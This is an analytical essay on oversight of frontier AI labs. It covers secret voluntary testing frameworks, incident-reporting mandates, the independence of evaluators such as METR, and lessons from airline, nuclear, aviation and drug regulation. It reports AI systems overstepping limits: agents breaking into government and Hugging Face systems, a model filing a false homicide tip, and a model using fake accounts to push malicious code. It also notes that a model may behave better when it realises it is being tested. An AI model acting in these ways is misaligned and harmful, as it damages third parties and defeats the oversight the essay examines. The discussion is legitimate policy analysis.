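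Officials receive test results and can also help choose the trusted partners that get early access to a model. Early access to a powerful model is valuable to any company. A bank that has it, for example, can repair its systems before its competitors do. The order's stated purposes for this access, promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, are broad enough to justify including almost any large company. An official could therefore use the list of partners to reward a friendly firm, and a lab could use it to please its best customers. Nothing suggests that either has happened under the order, but outsiders would need to see the list and the reasons for it to find out.

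Involving the NSA creates another conflict. The agency knows far more than CAISI about how foreign spies attack computers, which is a good reason to involve it, but it also breaks into foreign computers itself, so it may want the models for its own operations. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported in August that the agency was taking a key role in the testing programme. The order calls for limits on how officials may use a model that a lab lends them, but leaves the details to the framework.

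### A framework for companies' eyes only

The framework was due by 1 August. On 3 August the White House announced that it was final, but officials had not disclosed the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The next day, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies went to Washington to review what Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, called the current draft. The White House had no plans to publish the framework, and it was still unpublished in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

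Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. His complaint is mostly right. Keeping the test questions secret is justified, because labs could train their models to do well on published questions, and hackers could learn from them what officials fear most. But those risks are no reason to withhold from the public who runs the tests, how long they take, or what a lab can do if it disagrees with the result.

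### Promises to company boards

The September accord, formally the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", took a different approach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as the companies that joined. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give the responsible staff enough authority to prevent unauthorised hacking. Each would also hire an independent external auditor to report to a committee of the company's own board.

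Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that no public authority receives the audits. A board can dismiss a chief executive, but directors owe their duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, and may see little reason to publish a finding that would lower the share price.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He defended self-policing partly by saying that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine. CAISI's evaluations are evidence against that claim, and so is his own June order, which would have been pointless if outsiders couldn't test models.

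Both sides could present the accord as progress. The President got a public ceremony five weeks before the midterms, when many voters were worried about AI. The labs got his endorsement of self-regulation while he continued to oppose new federal legislation. They got no promise that this arrangement would last, because the text allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

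The accord may also have acquired some legal weight. On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how it expects companies to handle AI under existing law. According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the guidance cited the accord on the need for internal controls, though the department denied that it would be a "general regulator" of AI. A prosecutor investigating a lab could therefore ask whether it had kept its voluntary promises, but the lab can't easily predict when a prosecutor will care about them.

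### When reporting became "not optional"

On 9 October, ten days after the accord, the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Anthropic had just told them about the visa applications that one of its test models had submitted. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they said in a statement published in full in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). In *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) called the statement a striking assertion of federal authority so soon after the President had endorsed a voluntary system.

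The task force's leaders called reporting a "critical national security obligation", but they cited no statute, named no penalty, and set no deadline more precise than "immediately". California's SB 53 gives labs 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the state can seek fines. The federal demand was broader and sounded tougher, but the California law was more specific about what labs had to report.

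A week later NIST, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, published more precise guidance, also voluntary. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, explains that its central term, "control incident", means an event in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the lab. Attacks in which an outsider tricks the model into misbehaving are classified separately. The guidance also covers near-misses, and the agencies ask labs to keep logs that nobody can secretly alter and to investigate the causes before restarting a system.

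These reports could be among the most useful things governments get from labs, because they describe what models have actually done. They also create a legal risk for the lab that writes them. As Hoefer notes, a candid report may record what engineers knew and which safeguards failed, and people suing the company could use that as evidence.

The record so far suggests that labs need encouragement to report incidents promptly. An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip in July, but the company didn't notice until late September and told the police in early October. OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government health portal, and told the Australian government on 10 September, through a public mailbox. Both labs were slow, though Anthropic's longest delay was in noticing the incident, while OpenAI's was in reporting one it already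 knew about.

It is unclear whether the task force offered labs anything in return at its November meeting. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, an article on a software company's website, says that officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relying on Reuters, says instead that the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks. The second account has the better source, so we shouldn't assume that labs have been offered any protection.

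Such an offer could be reasonable if it covered only what a lab promptly reported and was open to every lab on published terms. If officials decided case by case whether to forgive what a lab reported, they would have a new favour to trade.

### The case for voluntary arrangements

Speed is probably the best argument for voluntary testing. Trump gave agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they had something to show the companies almost on time. Congress has passed no comparable law, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technical change had made the House AI task force's proposals obsolete. A statute that named particular tests might go out of date just as fast. NIST says the CAISI agreements are flexible enough to respond to rapid advances in AI.

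Voluntary testing also makes it easier for labs and governments to share secrets with each other. Officials can warn a lab about an attack that a foreign intelligence service is planning, and the lab can show officials a model that its competitors don't know about. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's former chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust require labs to collaborate with the government and others.

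Labs may be more helpful when testing is voluntary, because they aren't preparing for a legal fight. They already give CAISI versions of their models without safeguards, and engineers who trust the testers can tell them where to look for problems. If testing were compulsory, a lab's lawyers might insist on handing over only what the law required. This is plausible, but nobody has compared voluntary and compulsory testing for frontier models, and a lab could still volunteer more than the law required.

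A lab that doesn't need a licence can release a model without waiting for an official's permission. That protects small companies from a costly barrier. It should also protect every lab from officials who might demand a favour in return for approval, as long as those officials have no other way to stop a release.

### The case against

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, complained in July that American labs were living under "regulation without transparent or complete rules". He told Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, that businesses can't plan without rules. Smith thinks officials should assess frontier models before release, and that they were right to act on an urgent warning about Fable 5. But he objected that export controls were the only regulatory tool they had.

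Microsoft sells AI services around the world, so it has an interest in convincing foreign customers that the US government won't suddenly cut them off. Smith may still be right, but the public needs a different kind of transparency from the kind a company wants. Less than four weeks after his interview, Microsoft attended the meeting where officials showed companies the framework. A private briefing may be enough for a company to plan its releases, but it doesn't help anyone else judge whether the rules are good or officials apply them fairly.

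Secret rules also make selective pressure hard to detect. Nolan notes that OpenAI and Anthropic went through different processes within weeks of each other, with no published standard for either, and that the government had not disclosed how it chose trusted partners. The models may have posed different risks, but without the criteria, neither a favoured nor a punished lab can prove that its treatment was correct.

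People who fear the technology itself are most troubled by the lack of sanctions. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* quotes Senator Bernie Sanders's view that the June order "does almost nothing to protect Americans". His criticism is unfair to the testers, who do find and help to fix real flaws. But a lab could withhold its most worrying model, which is the one officials most need to see. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public shouldn't have to rely entirely on faith in institutions when there could be evidence that people can check. At the moment, we have to trust labs to submit the right models and officials to test them properly.

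These objections don't all call for the same remedy. Publishing the rules would help Smith but wouldn't compel anyone to follow them. Adding penalties would satisfy Sanders, but if the criteria remained secret, penalties would give officials more bargaining power than they have now.

### How voluntary is it?

Testing is voluntary in that no federal law requires a lab to take part. But the order's ban on creating a licensing system applies only to the part of the order that contains it, and a later clause preserves agencies' existing powers. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers for the June suspension, and the head of its export-control bureau has since hinted that other labs could face something similar.

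Even a small chance of a second suspension could persuade a lab to cooperate. If each day off the market costs a lab $20 million, as in the earlier example, an 18-day suspension would cost it $360 million. Refusing to take part would then cost the lab $18 million on average if it raised the chance of a suspension by only 5 percentage points. Lending officials a model for a few weeks probably costs much less than that, particularly if the lab is still running its own tests. So the lab would take part even if it thought the government's tests were useless.

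The threat can't explain all of the cooperation. Anthropic and OpenAI signed their first agreements almost two years before the suspension, and supported the May draft before anyone had used export controls in this way. Meta had no announced agreement with CAISI in May and suffered no known penalty. For Anthropic and OpenAI, "voluntary" was a fair description until June 2026, and it remains fair for testing by UK AISI, which has no comparable power behind it. For an American lab with a strong hacking model, it is now misleading. **The lab may lawfully refuse, but it can't know what refusing would cost.**

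There also appears to be no public list of the models that labs have submitted under the framework since August, or of those they have kept back. Officials saw OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its public launch on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model, but both came before the framework. In late August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" models, but did not say which companies were taking part. Emergent reports that the task force discussed testing by the NSA and CAISI in November, so the programme was apparently still running.

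Without a public record of testing, we can't tell whether the threat of export controls has made labs more cooperative, or whether the government treats some labs more leniently than others. The government could publish the names of the released models it has tested and the dates it received them, while keeping the results secret. This would tell hackers almost nothing, and it would show if a lab had stopped taking part.

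## Can outside evaluators stay independent of the labs?

Some outside evaluators have stayed independent enough to criticise labs in public repeatedly. But no US federal law entitles them to see an unreleased model, so they work with what a lab chooses to show them, and the lab often has a say in what they publish. The best-documented example is METR, a nonprofit that studies whether labs are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents.

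### How an evaluator can depend on a lab

An evaluator first needs access. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, METR (2026) ran it on 38 difficult software tasks and received little further information from the company. METR thought the model probably couldn't reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. But it couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities, and it said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information.

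Anthropic was more forthcoming about Claude Mythos 5.1. METR (2026) reported in September that the company had supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire, made a staff member available for an interview and given METR ten working days with the model. METR ran only a few tests of its own, so most of its evidence came from the company it was assessing.

Labs have good reason to be careful about sharing secrets with outside evaluators. In March, attackers stole a key from METR and used it to run public models at METR's expense. In May, attackers probed its systems for weaknesses. METR (2026) believes nobody reached sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

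Labs also want to stop evaluators from publishing secrets, but a lab with the right to block publication can use it to suppress embarrassing findings. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which of their non-public evidence it could publish. METR said the companies had held back nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

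METR takes no money from frontier labs, but it accepts free use of their models for research. SE Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that this free access is worth a great deal, since access to models is the main thing labs sell. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it compensates outside testers with payments, free use of its models or both, and that no payment depends on what they find. That rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a tester may still hope that the lab will hire it again. (The next section describes an experiment on who pays auditors.) Unpaid evaluators have a similar worry, because they can't study unreleased models if labs stop inviting them.

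Apollo Research, a British organisation, tests whether models deceive the people who use and train them. In 2025 it advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic published this advice in its launch document, adding that it had since fixed a bug in that version. Later that year Apollo and OpenAI developed a way of training models to scheme less. The research was useful, but an evaluator that helps design a safety method has a stake in finding that the method works.

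Commercial evaluators can have a different kind of tie to a lab, because they may also sell services built on its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the lab they evaluate or depend on it financially. It names the consulting firm Accenture as one of Anthropic's evaluators, alongside METR and the biosecurity group SecureBio. Accenture is too big to need Anthropic's money, but in December 2025 it agreed to train about 30,000 staff to use Claude so that it could sell more services built on the model. A damning evaluation of Claude might therefore hurt Accenture's business.

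People also move between evaluators and labs, as they do between labs and governments. An Anthropic employee recently left for METR, and two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had come from evaluators, one from UK AISI and the other from Apollo.

### METR's October review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The company argues that catastrophe was unlikely for roughly three reasons. Its models probably lack strong abilities to do harm covertly. They probably aren't severely misaligned. And if they are, Anthropic's monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent much of the harm.

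On 20 October, METR staff published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which they describe as "relatively lightweight". They used only the internal version of the risk report and didn't have the wider access that Anthropic began giving METR that month.

Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put much less weight on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

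These judgements are consistent. We can be sure that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe without knowing whether it would try to. But this reassurance lasts only until models become capable enough, and they are improving quickly. In November, METR again agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low in July. It also thought the models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning of automated AI research.

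The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public version could have been too reassured. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the private version, even though METR couldn't share the examples.

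Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments, none of them to the review's conclusions. This is decent evidence that METR can be critical while a lab holds a veto, but weaker evidence that vetoes are harmless, since the public sees only the reviews that labs don't veto. As a hypothetical example, if an evaluator wrote ten reviews, three of them damning, and labs vetoed two of those three, the public would see eight reviews, only one of them damning, and would think that serious problems are less than half as common as they are.

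### Better access, but less public evidence

On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had started giving six METR staff access to its internal systems similar to what its own risk assessors have. It gave up its veto over METR's conclusions but kept the right to remove confidential information. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material.

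The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This could be a sincere safety concern, since faster rivals might make the race more dangerous, but secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead.

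METR says that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement where they would most want to check it. In September Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. If evaluators explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can form their own views, and labs will find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly evaluators. By this standard the November assessment was disappointing, although the evaluators had seen far more than METR's reviewers had in October.

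Disclosing the redactions still helps a lot, because METR can at least say that important evidence exists and that Anthropic removed it. Without disclosure, the public would be unable to interpret an evaluator's silence, like Congress in Laffont and Tirole's model.

A lab can also learn from preparing for an outside review, even before the reviewer reads anything. In July Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed some transcripts, which staff found in August while collecting material to send to METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

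### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

An evaluator also depends on employees who are willing to talk. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had helped investigate how its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had also brought in METR to examine the incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

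The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 1 October, reporting an allegation that three fired OpenAI safety researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing*, 2026). A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

OpenAI replied on 9 October that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called these a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It gave no further details of what the researchers had done.

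Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he communicated with METR but did not explain further. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. The letter said he had carefully removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

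Much of both accounts could be true. Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR but told it something he wasn't allowed to share. To judge the dispute, one would want to see the policy, the messages and OpenAI's agreement with METR. OpenAI's case would look weak if METR was already entitled to the information, but much stronger if the researchers passed on trade secrets that METR didn't need. The companies' competitive interests make leaks a real concern, but OpenAI's public explanation is too vague for anyone to check.

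The vagueness can harm outside evaluation. In their letter, the three worried that communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss them, the remaining staff can't easily tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and many will sensibly say less. Anthropic's arrangement has the same weakness, because METR's six staff can search the company's systems but still need employees to tell them which documents matter and what those documents leave out.

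### How test results become publicity

Labs describe outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish when they launch a model. METR wrote the first draft of the summary of its tests in the system card for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could then edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR disclosed this on its own website under the heading "Note on independence". The disclosure is admirable, but it doesn't show what Anthropic changed.

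A lab can also mention an evaluation without reporting the result. In its October announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had "worked with METR on several reviews of our Risk Reports" over the past year. It linked to the reviews, which were less flattering than that sentence.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim in February that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought Anthropic's report didn't adequately support it. The report relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, which METR considered too small, too coarse in its answer options and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied solely on the report. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after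 the model's release, including METR's own tests.

So "METR agreed that the risk was very low" would be a true summary of the review and a badly misleading one.

When Anthropic prepared to revise the report, METR published separate reviews of the original and the expected changes, and recommended that people read the review of the original. Without that review, Anthropic could have corrected the report without readers learning what had been wrong with it. METR had done the same in March, when Anthropic revised an earlier report on whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work.

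Labs can use outside test results to defend themselves as well as to advertise. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic replied the same day by citing tests that the US government, UK AISI and others had helped to run before the launch. It said the tests showed that Fable's safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any previously released model.

This was a reasonable point, because if one part of the government had helped test Fable before release, another part should have been ready to explain what had changed. But the statement quoted neither government's testers, so readers had only Anthropic's description of their findings. Tests before a launch also can't rule out a flaw discovered later.

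UK AISI sometimes publishes interpretations that differ from a lab's. In one of its tests, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The improvement might come from better training or from the models realising they were being tested. Only the first explanation would be good publicity, and readers could assume it was correct if a system card gave just the scores.

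### Are evaluators too close to effective altruism?

Some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the leading companies. Critics have singled out METR staff for their ties to both the labs and effective altruism, Curi (2026) reported in September in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. Effective altruism is a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many of its members consider an AI catastrophe one of the world's most pressing problems.

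Curi's most striking example is that one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. The dates are consistent with this, since METR published its report on 26 August and news of his appointment appeared on 9 September. But discussions about a board seat usually begin before the announcement, so it would help to know when Christiano's began and whether the investigator knew about them.

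Gyges makes a broader case against METR's independence. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some lab employees. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors, if applied to METR, would probably force it to stop evaluating Anthropic. METR also told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, while a bank can't remove its supervisors.

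The funding links are more indirect. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which received money from Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder then called Open Philanthropy. Gyges says Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. More recently, METR received $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits there is no proof.

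I find Gyges convincing on authority and staffing. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, and six people can't watch a company of that size. The claim that METR was "never" meaningfully independent is harder to accept, because METR had already called one of Anthropic's risk reports inadequate and caught a counting error in it. METR's October review, which came after Gyges wrote in September, is further evidence against the claim.

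The two accusations also imply opposite biases, since an evaluator who fears an AI catastrophe might exaggerate the danger, while one with friends at a lab might play it down. Both could be true if METR is harsh towards OpenAI but gentle with Anthropic, which has closer links to effective altruism. METR's criticisms of Anthropic count against this, though a better test would compare how it treated the two labs when they gave it similar access and made similar mistakes.

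Defenders of the current evaluators say that AI research has always been a small, close-knit field and that former lab employees are well suited to the work. That explains the evaluators' ties to the labs but doesn't remove them. Financial auditors also need to understand the companies they audit, yet they still have to give up certain relationships with those companies.

Finding a substitute has been difficult. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs review each other's models, which would give each reviewer a motive to find fault and a chance to learn its rivals' secrets. A former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack, whose technical reputation might appeal to people of any party, though one person could examine very little. Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, told Curi that many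 evaluations focus on performance and neglect issues such as how often a model introduces security flaws into software.

Booz Allen has no obvious connection to effective altruism, so Republicans who distrust METR might prefer it. But it earns nearly all its revenue from the federal government, so whichever party is out of power could reasonably ask whether the firm would contradict an administration that wanted to clear a favoured lab or punish an unpopular one. Every evaluator with enough expertise may have ties to labs or officials. A finding would be more persuasive if evaluators with opposite biases reached it from the same evidence, for example if METR and Accenture both concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. For now, the lab under examination usually decides which evaluators see that evidence, though some proposals in a later section would change this.

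## What has worked against capture in other industries?

AI oversight is too new for anyone to know which safeguards against capture will last. Birhane and colleagues want AI policy to borrow from earlier efforts in other sectors, some of which have decades of experience. That experience is often hard to interpret because governments usually reform a whole industry at once, leaving no comparison group. The main exception is a reform of factory audits in India, which researchers tested in a randomised experiment.

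### Control over entry: American airlines

From 1938, the US Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. It confirmed the rights of the 16 airlines already flying, and by the mid-1970s it had refused nearly a hundred applications for new service. Air travel grew nearly 230-fold between 1939 and 1974, while the number of trunk airlines, which carried almost 90% of domestic passengers, fell to 11.

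The Board did not control airlines that flew within a single state, so economists could compare them with the airlines it regulated. Theodore Keeler used the costs of Pacific Southwest Airways, a Californian airline, to estimate what the trunk airlines would have charged if they had been free to choose their routes and fares. GAO, Congress's auditor, checked and extended his work in *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*. It estimated that fares from 1969 to 1974 were 22% to 52% too high, which cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

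GAO warned that these figures were not exact, since nobody could observe a deregulated national industry. Under deregulation, passengers would also have had to accept fuller planes and fewer flights on some routes. Because the airlines couldn't compete on price, they competed by flying more often, with more empty seats, so they didn't keep all the extra money as profit. Protection from new rivals can therefore cost customers a lot without making the protected firms very rich.

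After protecting the airlines for decades, the Board helped to end this system once outsiders had measured what it cost. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings in 1975 after the Board proposed guidelines that would have ended cheap transatlantic charter fares, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Airline Deregulation*. The Board's own review committee then recommended deregulation. Congress agreed in 1978, although most large airlines objected, and the Board closed at the end of 1984.

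Deregulation was easier because a separate agency handled safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified aircraft, pilots and mechanics whether or not the Board regulated the airline, so Congress could open the market without changing the safety rules. GAO also cited studies that found economic regulation had little effect on safety.

A licence for frontier models could follow either agency's approach. Officials could approve every lab that meets a safety standard, or they could require labs to meet the standard and also decide whether the market needs another lab. The airline evidence is a strong argument against the second approach. It is less helpful for judging the first, where the main barrier to newcomers would be the cost of compliance.

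GAO's estimate also depended on a comparison with airlines that federal regulators had left alone. Similar comparisons for AI would be harder if Congress overrode every state AI law.

### Separating promotion from regulation: nuclear power

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed reactors. In 1974 Congress split it, giving the licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the research and promotion to another agency. Many of the old regulatory staff moved to the NRC and brought their rules and habits with them.

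In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A presidential commission led by the mathematician John Kemeny found that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. The NRC became much stricter afterwards, so the accident may have changed it more than the 1974 law did.

The NRC could still put a company's finances ahead of safety. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that inspectors could look for cracks, but the agency let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner expense.

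Many people in the nuclear industry complain that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is too cautious, rather than too close to the industry. In 2012 it approved the construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. That gap is poor evidence of independence, though, because rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand had already put most companies off building reactors.

Japan made the same reform in 2012, when it created a separate nuclear regulator. Before the Fukushima disaster in 2011, the regulator had belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and a parliamentary inquiry later concluded that the industry had captured it. In 2024 the new regulator refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault beneath it, the first refusal of its kind. But the disaster would probably have made the old regulator stricter too.

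Nobody has measured the effect of separation alone in either country. Separation removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't change what the regulator's staff believe or who can dismiss its leaders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. The following month he dismissed one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason.

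CAISI would have one less conflict if another agency took over its job of defending American labs against foreign rules. UK AISI would too if its department didn't also make deals with labs. But a separate body could still face almost the same political pressure if it answered to the same minister or president.

### Delegated checking: Boeing and the 737 MAX

The FAA has long relied on manufacturers' employees to check that aircraft meet its rules. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work for the agency. There were about 1,500 of them at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised them.

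Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor led the plane's software to push its nose down repeatedly. The House transportation committee investigated and reported in 2020 that Boeing had made the software more powerful during development without important FAA officials knowing. A Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. Several Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about this and didn't tell the agency.

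These employees owed their careers to Boeing. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. Boeing later admitted in a settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer employee who acts on the agency's behalf. It also required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, barred them from interfering with these employees' work, and limited how far the FAA can delegate the checking of new safety-critical features. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new 737 MAX in 2019.

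The reforms did not end the pressure on the FAA's representatives, although the FAA did find out about a later instance of it. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The next month, an expert review requested by Congress reported that Boeing's changes had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation against the representatives. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing resume some final inspections, in alternate weeks. That same month it proposed fining the company about $3.1 million, partly because a Boeing employee had pressed a representative to approve a plane the representative had found non-compliant.

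Delegation is sometimes reasonable. Flying became far safer during the decades when the FAA relied on it, and the agency could never hire enough engineers to check every part itself. The Boeing case suggests that delegation fails when there are too few supervisors to know what to ask and the employees doing the checks fear their employer.

Labs also do most of the testing of their own models, and American officials have less power over them than the FAA had over Boeing. The FAA could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but that power didn't help while its officials misunderstood the software. AI testers, however, can run a model thousands of times themselves if the lab gives them access, whereas the FAA had to rely heavily on Boeing's documents.

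### Deadlines and industry fees: American drug reviews

In the 1980s many patients and companies complained that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took too long to approve new drugs. Congress responded in 1992 with a law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency had to meet deadlines for 90% of its reviews. If it missed them, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

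Daniel Carpenter, who had re-examined Stigler's trucking data, reported with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn in March 2008 that drugs the FDA approved shortly before a review deadline were more likely to cause serious safety problems later. The FDA found errors in their data and disputed the conclusion. Carpenter admitted some mistakes but replied that the agency's own records also contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected figures covered 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005, with a 15% chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so a few wrong entries could noticeably change that rate.

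A later, more thorough study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012), began by examining when the FDA had approved 1,034 drugs since 1950. For urgent drugs with a six-month deadline, a drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen nearly twelvefold. For ordinary drugs, approvals bunched around the twelfth month until Congress shortened the deadline to ten months in 1997, and then around the tenth. That shift is good evidence that the deadlines caused the bunching.

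Carpenter and colleagues then compared 337 drugs approved after the law took effect. The odds that a drug would later need a new "black-box" warning, the most serious kind, were 3.27 times as high if the FDA had approved it in the last two months before its deadline. The odds of a withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. If 5% of other drugs later needed a black-box warning, a ratio of 3.27 would mean that about 15% of the drugs approved just before the deadline needed one.

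The explanation that reviewers rushed is more convincing than the alternative, that difficult drugs take longer to review and would have caused more trouble whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues accounted for each drug's disease, novelty and priority status. Their comparison group also included drugs that the FDA approved after the deadline, which should have been the hardest if difficulty were the explanation. Some doubt remains because the study wasn't an experiment.

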